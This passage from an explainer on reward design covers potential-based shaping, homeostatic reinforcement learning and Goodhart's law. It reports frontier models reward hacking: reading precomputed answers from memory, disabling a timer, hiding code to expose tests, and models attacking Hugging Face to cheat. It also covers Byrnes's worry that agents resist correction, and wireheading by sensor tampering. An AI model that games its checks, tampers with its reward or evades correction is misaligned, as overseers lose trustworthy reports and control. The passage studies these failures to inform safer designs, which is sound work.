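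Muraven's agent rewards itself for lesson plans while it waits for exam results. If it uses potential-based shaping, these rewards can't make a useless lesson plan worthwhile in the long run, but they also can't keep the agent working if it has stopped caring about the exams. A formula that does motivate it also gives it a reason to pursue lesson plans at the expense of exam results.

Shaping does help an agent learn. The robot's first step forward scores 1.4 and its first step back −0.4, so it can learn which is better before it has reached the door. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a standard family of learning methods, shaping has the same effect as adding Φ to the agent's initial estimates of how good each situation is. Shaping therefore acts as a hint about where reward lies, and experience eventually overrides the hint if it is wrong.

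The best hint is the true value of each state. In the corridor, with one point for arrival, a square at distance d is worth γ to the power d − 1. If the designer uses this as the potential, every step towards the door scores 0 and every other choice scores below 0. The robot then only has to find the action that scores 0. But a designer who knows the true values has already solved the task, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Ng and colleagues based some of their potentials on distances and others on subgoals. In one of their grids, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had collected.

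Even a perfect potential can fail to help if the agent's initial value estimates are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent the true values as its potential on a 25-by-25 grid. With initial estimates of 0, it learned quickly, but its performance took a while to settle. Initial estimates of 0.01 fixed that. With initial estimates of 1 or −1, it still hadn't settled on a good policy after 100,000 training steps. An agent that starts at 1 gets worse results than it estimated from every action, so it has to try them all. One that starts at −1 may get a better result than it estimated from a bad action and keep choosing it.

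The shaped reward can also have the wrong sign for a single step. In a longer corridor, a robot 20 squares from the door gets a reward of 20 − 0.9 × 21 = 1.1 for stepping backwards. A step forward gets 2.9, so the two steps are ranked correctly, but a robot that hasn't yet tried going forward will at first learn that going backwards is rewarded.

The end of an episode also needs care. If the designer stops a robot that has stood still for ten steps, its total is 5 − 0.9¹⁰ × 5 = 3.26, while a robot close to the door at that moment gets nearly 5. The robot therefore again has a motive to be near the goal when time runs out. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual fix, which Marek Grześ proposed in 2017. The designer sets the potential to 0 at the last step of every episode, whatever state the agent is in.

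The classical theorem also assumes that the potential stays fixed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that in many current systems the guidance changes during training, for example when the system is still learning its measure of distance. Work since the classical theorem has extended its guarantee to potentials that change over time. The added rewards still cancel if the designer subtracts at each step exactly the reading that was added at the step before. If the designer recalculates the old reading with the new measure, the two no longer cancel, and the difference remains as an extra reward.

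Forbes and colleagues apply the same approach to other internal rewards, including rewards for curiosity. Their method converts such a reward into potential-based form, so that it no longer affects which policy is best. In two small test environments, this kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training. The method has the same drawback as before, since a curiosity reward that can't change the best policy also gives the agent no reason to be curious.

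### Lava and the goal

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's navigation experiments show how much the theorem and actual learning can differ. Their agents had to cross a 9-by-9 grid from one corner to the opposite one. The grid was divided by a wall in one task and by a line of lava in the other, each with a single gap. Stepping into lava ended the episode with a reward of 0. The agents had no memory and saw only a window of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 squares.

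The researchers compared a reward given only on arrival with two kinds of shaping, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest open path. They divided each distance by its starting value, so that the shaping reward totaled 1.

In this set-up, an agent that dies in the lava collects the same discounted shaping total as one that reaches the goal. The theorem requires a potential of 0 at every final state, including lava, so when the agent falls in, its measured distance drops to 0 as if it had arrived. Similarly, if the corridor had an open stairwell next to the starting square, falling in would give the robot 5 points at once, compared with 1.4 for a step towards the door. Only the reward for arriving makes the goal better than the lava, so an agent that maximised shaping alone would be indifferent between them.

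The optimal policy avoids the lava, but agents don't follow it early in training. With the larger window, 23 percent of episodes in the first 500,000 training steps ended in lava when the agent had only the arrival reward, compared with 29 percent with shortest-path shaping and 53 percent with straight-line shaping. With the smaller window, the figures were 19, 43 and 58 percent. These deaths do little harm in a simulator, but for an agent that learns in the real world they could matter more than the final policy.

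The next table shows the agents' average success rate, between 0 and 1, over the whole of training. Each entry is the mean of 10 runs.

| Task and window | Arrival reward only | Straight-line shaping | Shortest-path shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Shortest-path shaping helped in the lava task. Agents with only the arrival reward soon learned to avoid dying, but with the larger window they still ran out of time in about a fifth of episodes at the end of training, usually without getting through the gap. The shortest-path distance leads agents through the gap, unlike the straight-line distance, which was no better than having no shaping. The advantage of shortest-path shaping over the arrival reward alone was borderline with the larger window (p =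 0.0499) and much clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007).

In the wall task there was little left to improve, and with the smaller window shaping seems to have done harm. Three of the ten agents with shortest-path shaping got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the bonus that shaping gives an agent for staying far from the goal. In the failed runs, an agent that looped until time ran out collected about 2.6 points without discounting, while one that reached the goal collected about 2.1. They shifted the potential by a constant, which turned the bonus into a small penalty. Two of ten agents still failed, so the bonus can't fully explain the failures, and their cause is still unknown.

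The experiments used small grids, small samples and a single learning algorithm, but they are enough to show that rewards with the same optimal policy can produce very different agents. A designer who relies on the theorem knows what a fully trained agent would do, but much less about how a particular agent will turn out.

### Hunger, thirst and drive

Animals seem to manage with a reward for progress towards goals they can never finish, such as staying warm and fed. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) presents a mathematical model of how this could work. If reward were defined as whatever animals seek, it would be circular to say that animals seek reward. To avoid this, Keramati and Gutkin define reward in terms of physiological stability, which researchers can observe.

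The state of the body is a list of levels h₁, h₂ and so on, for quantities such as glucose and temperature. Each has an ideal level, which can be written g₁, g₂ and so on, and the ideal levels together form the setpoint. The drive measures how far the body is from its setpoint:

D = (|g₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |g₂ − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m).

The numbers n and m control how steeply the drive rises. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it. This is the plain difference again, with the drive D as the distance.

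For a single need with n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the deficit. A meal that restores one unit is worth 9 − 4 = 5 to an animal with a deficit of three, and 1 − 0 = 1 to an animal with a deficit of one. An animal already at its setpoint gets 0 − 1 = −1, so it stops eating. When n > m > 1, the model also reproduces how a strong need makes rewards for other needs less attractive.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking reward and staying stable are the same objective. Their proof covers every course of events that ends at the setpoint, and it uses the rearrangement that gave the robot's 4.10:

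total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

D₀ is the starting drive, which the animal can't change. If γ is less than 1, maximising the total reward is equivalent to minimising the discounted sum of deviations.

The result makes progress more promising as a reward for maintenance goals. The current reward is zero whether a heating system holds a room at 20 degrees or leaves it stuck at 12, but an agent that adds up future rewards can distinguish the two cases. It can gain 8 points by heating the room from 12 degrees to 20, but once there it can only lose points, because letting the room drop to 18 and warming it again earns −2 + 0.9 × 2 = −0.2.

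An agent of this kind can also act before anything has gone wrong. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin use as a test case, rats heard or saw a distinctive cue before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, which suggests that they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent with the drive-reduction reward learned to do the same, because warming up early is penalized slightly but prevents a larger deviation that would be penalized more.

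### Why the agent has to discount

The equivalence depends on discounting. Suppose a body is two degrees too warm, and let the drive be the number of degrees from normal. If the body cools by two degrees at once, the reward is 2. If it first warms by three more degrees and then cools by five, the reward is −3 + 5γ. With γ = 0.9 this is 1.5, so the direct route is better. With γ = 1 both routes earn 2, although the second could be fatal. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to an hour's walk on a hill, from a drop-off point to a pick-up point. If descents are rewarding, climbs are punishing and the near future counts more, the best plan is to go down early and stay at the bottom as long as possible. Without discounting, the climbs and descents cancel and every route is equally good.

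They conclude that discounting, which can look like mere impatience, is necessary for stability. This is a difficulty for an artificial agent, because γ may have to be close to 1 for the agent to care about results far in the future. At γ = 0.99 the dangerous route earns 1.95 and the safe one 2, so a small gain elsewhere could outweigh the difference. Making the drive steeper, for example by using the square of the deviation, widens the gap from 0.05 to 0.25, because a brief excursion reduces the total reward by (1 − γ) times the drive at its worst point.

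Simulations suggest that an agent may stay safe even when its reward doesn't require it. Keramati and Gutkin started an agent 30 units from its setpoint and let it move one unit at a time. In a million trials it never went beyond 40 units. Among 100,000 such agents, over 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61. The agents stayed within bounds even with γ = 1. An agent that moves away usually steps back soon, and by then it has learned that the outward step lost it reward. But these agents could always step back, whereas a body that has gone above 45 degrees can't recover, so an agent in that position can't learn from the mistake.

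The model also shows that a small extra reward can shift the agent's effective goal. Suppose each helping of a tasty food brings an extra reward T, whatever its effect on the body. When the drive is the square of the deviation and a helping adds K units, the agent behaves exactly as if its setpoint had moved up by T / 2K. With T = 2 and K = 1, it maintains a level one unit too high. The extra reward isn't potential-based, because the agent gains T by eating and no later penalty cancels it. In the simulations, the agent keeps overeating for as long as the tasty food is available.

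## When the measure of progress is wrong

All of these formulas take the distance to the goal as given, but a doctor can't directly measure how far a patient is from a cure. The doctor relies on temperature, blood counts and scans, which usually improve as the patient does. Similarly, a programmer trying to improve code relies on tests and running times.

Such goals partly concern things that nobody can observe yet. A cancer treatment has worked only if the tumour stays away, perhaps for years. The distance left to the goal is even harder to observe than the goal itself, because it depends on work still to be done. A programmer looking for a bug may be a minute or a week away from finding it, and the screen looks the same either way. Designers therefore reward the agent for improving a measurable stand-in that normally changes along with the goal.

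### Omission, delay and Goodhart's law

A measure of progress may leave out something that matters. Suppose an agent chooses a patient's drugs and its reward is the fall in blood pressure. Some of the drugs cause dizziness, but the reward doesn't include dizziness, so the agent will accept any amount of it to lower blood pressure by one more point. This fault is there from the start, and a designer may find it by asking what else the patient cares about.

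A stand-in for progress may also lag behind the real value. Suppose a heater warms a room by one degree a minute, and the thermometer shows the temperature of three minutes ago. An agent that switches off the heater when the reading reaches 20 has already heated the room to 23. Over the next three minutes the reading climbs to 23, and the agent gets a reward of −1 each minute. Because these rewards arrive after the agent has stopped heating, it may wrongly learn that switching off caused them.

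Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes a different fault. A measure that tracks a goal well can stop tracking it once someone tries to maximise the measure. Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 1 when its program passes the tests, and one attempt in 1,000 passes by a trick, such as editing the test file. On an easy task, where 500 attempts in 1,000 pass by solving the task, only one pass in 501 is a trick. On a hard task, where one attempt in 10,000 solves it, tricks outnumber real solutions ten to one. Training reinforces whatever passed, so on the hard task it mostly teaches the trick, even though the tests are equally good in both cases.

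Checking a measure against old records often reveals an omission or a delay. It is much less likely to reveal a Goodhart problem, because the people or agents behind those records weren't trying to raise that measure.

### Learning to recognise progress

Writing a distance formula by hand is laborious, so researchers now train networks to judge progress. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text. They give it a one-line description of a task, such as opening a drawer, and two camera images of a simulated robot arm, and ask which image is closer to the goal. A second network then learns a score r for each image from these answers, using the rule

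chance that A is closer than B = eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᴮ⁾).

If A scores one point higher than B, the rule gives the model a 73 percent chance of picking A. Müller and Kudenko map the score to the range from 0 to 0.9 and use it as the potential in potential-based shaping. The robot also gets a true reward of 1 at each step where the object is in its goal position.

In all seven tasks, the robot learned faster on average than with the true reward alone. In the button-pressing task, it even did better than with a hand-designed reward that had access to the objects' exact positions. Yet the model's judgements were poor. It picked the right image 59 percent of the time in the button task and 75 percent in its best task, which involved a microwave door. In two tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, it was right slightly less than half the time. One of the two models used also chose the second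 image at least 80 percent of the time, whichever image that was.

Müller and Kudenko also tested an earlier method that adds this kind of learned score directly to the true reward. It helped in the window and microwave tasks but hindered learning in three others, including the button task. Shaping can withstand errors that adding the score directly can't, because shaping can't change which policy is best. When the researchers replaced the model with an artificial judge that was always wrong, the robot still learned to open the door, though a wrong judge tended to slow learning at first.

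This tolerance depends on having the true reward. In a simulator, the program can check directly whether the drawer is open. A household robot would need its own way to detect this, and shaping doesn't correct the detector's errors.

Developers can define a language model's progress as the change in its chance of success. Suppose a model is solving a mathematics problem in steps. To estimate its chance of success at a given point, developers let it finish the solution 20 times from there and count the correct answers. If 4 of 20 are correct before a step and 14 of 20 after it, the step scores 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If the next step is a mistake that leaves 1 correct answer in 20, it scores 0.05 − 0.7 = −0.65.

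Once the model has given its answer, the chance of success is 1 or 0. The rewards add up to that final value minus the starting chance of 0.2, so this solution earns 0.8 if it is correct and −0.2 if it isn't, regardless of the steps in between. This is the attainment reward combined with potential-based shaping, with the chance of success as the potential. It identifies which step went wrong without rewarding promising steps over correct answers.

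The method takes a lot of computation because every step requires 20 extra solutions. Training a second network to estimate the chance of success takes less. If developers also use that network to score the finished answer, the total reward becomes its last estimate minus its first, and a tidy wrong solution can earn more than a clumsy correct one. Measured progress also depends on which model finishes the solution. A strong model can recover from a bad step, so the step barely lowers its chance of success, while the same step might ruin a weaker model's chances.

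### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also write the reward formula as a short program. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, write extra rewards for simulated agents. In most of the tasks, an agent has to find its way round a grid, often by fetching a key and unlocking a door.

The first attempts were unreliable. In three of nine grid tasks, agents did worse with the model's reward than with no extra reward. In the larger of two key-and-door tasks, agents succeeded 58 percent of the time on average, up from 2 percent without help, but the spread between runs was close to the largest possible, so with a typical reward agents succeeded either almost always or almost never. When the researchers trained agents five times on each of five of these rewards, the choice of reward accounted for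 about 96 percent of the variation in success.

Wang and colleagues found two recurring faults. In one, which they call reward flooding, small rewards for ordinary actions add up to more than the reward for finishing the task. One program gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles, much like Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle, and finished the task in about 5 percent of episodes. In the other, the model got details of the environment wrong, for instance by mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions. Rewards too small to have any effect were rarer.

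To repair the rewards, the researchers first trained each agent briefly. If its average reward was above 0.5 but it succeeded less than 20 percent of the time, Claude received a warning about reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward without doing what its designers meant it to measure. Claude then rewrote the program, up to three times. The table shows how often agents succeeded, depending on what information Claude had.

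| Feedback before rewriting | Larger key-and-door task | Key-and-corridor task |
|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Scores only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Scores and a list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Scores, the list and a specific diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Much of the improvement seems to come from the list of common faults. The specific diagnosis may add something, but with ten runs per condition the difference between the last two rows could be chance. When the first prompt already contained the list and full documentation, there was less to repair. With that prompt, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, reached 91 and 84 percent on the two tasks at the first attempt and 99.9 percent on both after revision. Across three models and two tasks, none of the six improvements was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

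The check for reward hacking compares the reward with a separate record of success, so it can give the wrong diagnosis when that record is wrong. On two simulated running tasks, which have no finish line, the recorded success rate was always zero. High rewards therefore set off the reward-hacking warning every time, and Claude responded by removing parts of the reward that had been working.

### How often frontier models game their scores

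The same fault appears in the most capable language models, which developers train partly by rewarding them for passing automatic checks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, gives some of the first measured rates. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of mainly software tasks, and in roughly 30 percent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

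In one case, o3 had to write a fast program. Its program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring code had already worked out, and switched off a function that the timer needed. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Earlier systems that exploited their rewards, such as a boat in a racing game that circled for points, had no information about what their designers wanted. Better understanding might have fixed those systems, but it evidently wasn't enough to stop o3.

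Instructions not to cheat made little difference either. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of 20 runs with the original prompt, 80 percent when told not to cheat, and 95 percent when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. METR knows of only one case of similar cheating among the people who attempted its tasks, although they were paid for high scores.

METR suggests several reasons for the gap between the two sets of tasks. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the whole scoring program, which made a trick easier to find. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and when a model is less likely to succeed honestly, tricks make up a larger share of what gets rewarded, as the test file example shows. The models received no reward during METR's tests, so METR takes the cheating as evidence of what they had learned in training.

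*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives later figures. It draws on work by METR, the coding-tool maker Cursor, and Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI systems.

| Model | Tasks | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (METR, 2025) | HCAST | Cheating in 0.7% of runs |
| o3 (METR, 2025) | RE-Bench | Cheating in about 30% of runs |
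| Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, early 2026) | Early version of MirrorCode, a coding test | Attempted cheating in about 80% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max (Cursor, June 2026) | SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs | 63% of successful solutions retrieved a known answer |
| Coding agents in real use (Transluce, August 2026) | Users' coding sessions | Severe misconduct in nearly 2% |

These rates count different things on different tasks, so they don't form a trend. An attempt to cheat may fail, and looking up a published fix is less serious than rewriting the scoring code. The Transluce figure is probably the most relevant to ordinary users, because it covers serious cases of agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work.

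It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Two of the comparisons that Rogero covers found that they generally do, each with one company's models as an exception. A third found the opposite. Task difficulty may explain some of the conflict, since models that behave well on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions. The methods of cheating have become more elaborate, though. In June 2026, METR found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hiding code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it was supposed to pass without seeing.

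METR warns that penalising the cheating detected during training also rewards cheating too subtle to detect, and suggests fixing the flaw in the scoring code instead. Rogero reports general agreement that tests with fewer loopholes reduce cheating, but agents often respond by looking for another loophole. For example, after losing access to answers on the web, some have searched for the test's source code and decoded the answers stored in it.

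### Measured signals under a user's guidance

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, propose a more flexible kind of reward based on measurements such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or a person's resting heart rate. They prefer these "grounded rewards" to experts' opinions of an answer before anyone has seen its consequences, because an agent trained on such opinions can't discover a strategy that the experts undervalue.

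A single signal of this kind would be a poor guide to what a user wants, so they add a second level. A network takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the world and produces the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken:

reward = w₁ × heart-rate score + w₂ × hours slept + w₃ × steps.

The user then reports how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts the weights or replaces the signals to raise satisfaction. The agent can learn from thousands of measurements for each report. Silver and Sutton argue that people could often correct a bad reward this way before it did great harm. An agent making paperclips, for instance, would get a different reward once people showed concern. Silver and Sutton compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when someone games them, and concede that it doesn't guarantee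 perfect alignment.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of such agents, argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the plan would fail with a sufficiently capable agent. The agent could raise one signal, the user's step count, by forcing the user to exercise endlessly or by strapping the step counter to a paint shaker. It could increase sleep by drugging the user. In his view, adjusting the weights on these signals doesn't help if every available combination leads to a terrible outcome, and he calls the space of possible rewards a "snake pit".

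His second argument is about correction. Developers today train an agent, watch what it does, and change the reward if they dislike the result. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time. But an agent that plans well enough will treat a likely correction as an obstacle to its goal, and may behave well until nobody can switch it off. Giving the agent only short-term goals would reduce the danger but also give up the long-term planning that makes the proposal attractive.

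Silver and Sutton answer these examples by ranking the user's satisfaction above the step count, since a user locked in a gym would be furious. They also expect experienced agents to notice distress and adapt, and they think real-world trials are slow enough to limit how fast AI can improve itself. But the system only has access to reported satisfaction, which is a stand-in for the real thing, and an agent that can force someone to exercise can also force them to report that they're satisfied.

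Byrnes's examples also don't prove his claim that every combination is dangerous. They cover a few signals, each pushed to an extreme by a very powerful agent, and he thinks a safe reward function probably exists. He also limits the argument to agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. Today's language models learn many of their habits from human writing, and he counts their apparent kindness as some evidence in their favour.

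The disagreement is therefore about whether corrections will arrive in time. For an agent that people can observe and switch off, Silver and Sutton are probably right that a bad reward is an ordinary engineering problem. An incident in 2026 suggests that the time available for correction can be short. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training, and the company noticed only when the system crashed. OpenAI closed the loopholes and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to use the same system, and soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Nobody has shown that these models were hiding from correction in the way Byrnes fears. But trial and error fixed one exploit without removing the models' reason to look for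 another.

### Paying for arrival or for progress

Agents learn much more easily from rewards for progress than from rewards for attainment, which are very sparse. In the larger key-and-door task, agents rewarded only for arriving succeeded 2 percent of the time, while agents given a human-written reward for the steps along the way succeeded every time.

A check on whether the agent has reached its goal is generally harder to game than a measure of its progress. The check only has to separate finished work from everything else, while a progress measure has to be right, or at least harmless, in every situation the agent can reach, and the agent may find the places where it is wrong. Because the check runs only once, designers can also make it thorough, with hidden tests or an expert's review, which would rarely be practical at every step.

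But many of the frontier models' tricks targeted tests of finished work. A program can pass its tests without working, so a reward for attaining a goal usually relies on a proxy too. An agent has fewer ways to exploit it than a reward for progress, though a capable agent may need to find only one.

When there is a reliable test for whether the agent has reached its goal, the safest design is probably to reward reaching the goal and use progress only for potential-based shaping, as Müller and Kudenko do. Errors in the progress measure then mainly slow training. A goal like keeping a patient healthy has no end point to test for. The designer has only the running measure of progress, with no record of success to compare it against in the kind of check that Wang and colleagues used.

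## Wanting the goal or wanting the signal

Suppose the delivery robot's designers have solved the measurement problem, so its counter adds a point only when the parcel reaches the door. Training could still have made the robot want either the point or the delivery, and the difference matters once the robot finds a way to raise the count without delivering the parcel.

Philosophers argued over the same question about people long before anyone could build such a machine. Someone who helps a neighbour usually enjoys it, and it isn't obvious whether they wanted to help or wanted the enjoyment.

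### Butler's argument

Psychological hedonism is the view that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and want everything else as a means to it. Joseph Butler, an English bishop, attacked it in the 1720s in the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons*. Eating food gives more pleasure than swallowing a stone, he pointed out, because people have an appetite for food and none for stones. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, sets out the argument in two steps:

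1. Some things give people pleasure only because they already wanted those things.
2. So people sometimes want the things themselves, as distinct from the pleasure.

The word "some" matters, since a cool breeze can please someone who hadn't wanted one.

Many philosophers have thought this refutes hedonism. Sober (1992) objects that Butler's premises concern what people want, whereas hedonism concerns why they want it. Suppose a friend tells a woman that sailing is a joy, and this makes her want to sail. When she does sail, she enjoys it because she had wanted to. Her desire came before her pleasure, as Butler requires, but her expectation of pleasure produced that desire, which is enough for hedonism to be true of her.

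The Scottish judge Lord Kames tried to close this gap in 1751. He argued that nobody can expect gratification from a kind deed until they want to do it, so the expectation can't produce the desire. Tilley replies that people can expect pleasure for other reasons, such as a friend's word or a resemblance to things they have enjoyed before. He also considers a weaker version of the claim, in which only well-founded expectations require a prior desire. This fails too, because long experience with similar things can make an expectation well-founded.

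Some philosophers think Butler was attacking a different view, that every desire is really a desire for pleasure. On this view, a man who says he wants a watch actually wants the pleasure he connects with owning one. Butler's premise contradicts this if "wanting a watch" has its ordinary meaning. But such a hedonist denies that it does, so Tilley thinks the argument assumes what it sets out to prove.

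Tilley thinks Butler's premise is still useful against the argument that people must have been after pleasure because they usually feel it when they get what they want. If Butler is right, a better explanation is that in many cases the pleasure comes from getting what they wanted, whatever made them want it.

The same caution is needed with an agent "motivated by attainment". The robot's counter goes up whenever the robot reaches the door, but this doesn't show that the robot wants the counter to go up, since the designers built the counter to track deliveries. Sober's objection also applies. The robot may head for the door only because training with points gave it that goal, so the regularity doesn't rule out a role for points.

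Butler also gives a reason to doubt that an agent could want only to attain its goals. As Adams explains Butler's view, people without desires for particular things would have nothing to be happy about. Similarly, such an agent would have nothing to attain until it had some other goal.

The comparison has an important limit. The pleasures Butler describes can't occur unless the person first wants something else, but a counter is just a number in a machine, and it can go up when nobody has attained anything.

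### The delusion box

An agent is wireheading when it tampers with its own reward, goal or inputs so that it registers success it has not had. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) traces the word to a 1969 science-fiction story by Larry Niven. The inspiration was a 1954 experiment in which researchers electrically stimulated rats' brains.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies wireheading with an imaginary device called the delusion box. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, which the agent can program to alter the observations. Each action therefore has two parts, an instruction to the box and an action in the world. The robot could stand still in the corridor and program the box to show it an open door.

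The agents are variations on AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and chooses the action with the highest expected value. No real computer could run it, but such an ideal planner is useful to study because its failures must come from what it is trying to maximise rather than from poor reasoning.

An agent that maximises reward simply programs the box to show the highest possible reward, which is 1, at every step. Let p be the probability it gives to the box being there, and r̄ the average reward it can earn per step without using it. With the box it expects at least p per step. Without it, it expects at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), even if it assumes a perfect reward in every world that has no box. It therefore uses the box at the latest when

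p > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that earns 0.5 per step by honest work will switch by the time it is 67 percent sure of the box, and one that earns 0.9 will switch by the time it is 91 percent sure.

An agent with a goal might seem safer, since it is after a result and not a stream of reward. Ring and Orseau argue that it will use the box too. Their goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 once, when it reaches the goal, and this value halves with every step it takes. If faking success takes m observations and achieving it takes n steps, the agent uses the box at the latest when

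p > 2ᵐ⁻ⁿ.

If the robot needs five steps to reach the door but only one fake observation to see itself there, it will use the box once it assigns the box a probability above 1/16.

The goal-seeking agent fails because Ring and Orseau define its goal with a utility function that takes only observations as input, rather than the state of the world. A picture of the parcel at the door therefore counts as much as a delivery.

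The two agents also lose different amounts of information when they delude themselves. The reward-maximiser can fake its reward and keep the rest of its observations accurate, but the goal-seeking agent has to replace its view of the world, so it can no longer see what is really happening. This matters when the world can damage the agent. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simple case where the environment can rewrite the agent's code, the ideal reward-maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because having its code rewritten is the only threat to its perfect reward. The goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then switch on the box. It might also pursue the real goal instead.

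Ring and Orseau find one exception, an agent that seeks knowledge. It values observations that rule out hypotheses about the world. If it programs the box to show an open door, seeing an open door rules out nothing, because it would see the same thing in any world that has a box. To keep learning, it has to let real observations through. They claim only that such an agent won't use the box consistently, and it might well try the box now and then to see how it works. Their argument covers an ideal version that can predict the effects of its actions perfectly, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly.

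Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. Such an agent would avoid the delusion box, but it has a serious drawback, which is that it would deliver a parcel only to find out what happened next. Their case against the other agents isn't conclusive either, because they describe most of their results as arguments and not proofs. They also assume that the agent maximises its reward, which *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes for trained agents.

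### A goal about the world

If the goal-seeking agent fails because its goal applies to observations, the obvious remedy is to apply the goal to the world, but an agent learns about the world only through observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes that the agent use its history of actions and observations to learn a model of the world. Its utility function then scores the state of the world according to that model.

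Hibbard uses his own dogs as an example. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their well-being by this belief. If he watches a film, what he sees is false, but he knows films are make-believe, so his beliefs about the dogs don't change.

A robot built this way would have learned that the box changes only what it sees. When it considers standing still and using the box to show itself an open door, its model predicts that it will see the door while the parcel stays in the corridor. The utility function scores the parcel's predicted position, so the plan has no utility.

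Using the box can even make such an agent worse off. In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, an agent scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the next position of a switch it can see. The switch takes a new random position every four steps. An agent that keeps watching can be sure of three guesses in four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages 0.875 points per guess. An agent that uses the box to permanently replace what it sees loses track of the switch, and its average falls to 0.5.

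This incentive to keep watching exists only because the switch is partly unpredictable. Hibbard notes that once an agent has an accurate model of a fully predictable world, it gains nothing from further observation. It would then have no reason to use or avoid the box.

Hibbard supports his proposal with only two examples, not a general proof. The proposal also requires designers to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. They might specify that John Smith should be healthy, and the agent would then have to find matches in its model for John Smith and his health. If it finds none, it has no goal. The agent could also learn a bad model, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that this causes simpler failures than wireheading, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves.

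Sensors and counters are also part of the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) considers a utility function equal to whatever the reward sensor shows. This function depends on the state of the world, as Hibbard's method requires, but an agent that has it will want to jam the sensor at its maximum. The goal has to apply to things other than the sensors, such as the pieces on a chessboard or the parcel in the corridor. Two plans with the same effect on the parcel then have the same value, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with the sensors.

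Designers can follow this rule when they write the goal themselves, but it is much harder to enforce when an agent has to work out its goal from the rewards it receives. The hypothesis "my goal is a high reading" fits every reward the agent could observe, including rewards it has faked, so no reward can count against it. Everitt and Hutter suggest that an agent might give this hypothesis too little weight at the start for it to matter, but they don't show that it would.

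An agent that learns its goal can also tamper with the evidence to end up with an easier goal. In one example, a chess agent assigns probability 2/3 to a loss being worth −1 and 1/3 to a loss being worth +1. It can keep the position level, which is worth 0 in either case, or lose on purpose, which has an expected value of −1/3 under its current beliefs. But it could also lose and jam its reward sensor at +1. Its learning rule treats a reward of +1 after a loss as proof that losing was the goal, so it values this plan at 1.

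Everitt and Hutter's remedy allows an action only if the rewards the agent expects to see afterwards match those its current beliefs about the goal predict. After a loss, those beliefs predict +1 with probability one-third, but the jammed sensor would show +1 for certain, so the rule excludes the plan and the agent keeps the position level. In a small simulation, an ordinary reward-maximiser always chose to rig its sensor, while under most settings an agent with this rule could choose only states with an unrigged sensor. The theory and the simulation cover a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer tasks for later work.

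### An agent that can edit its goal

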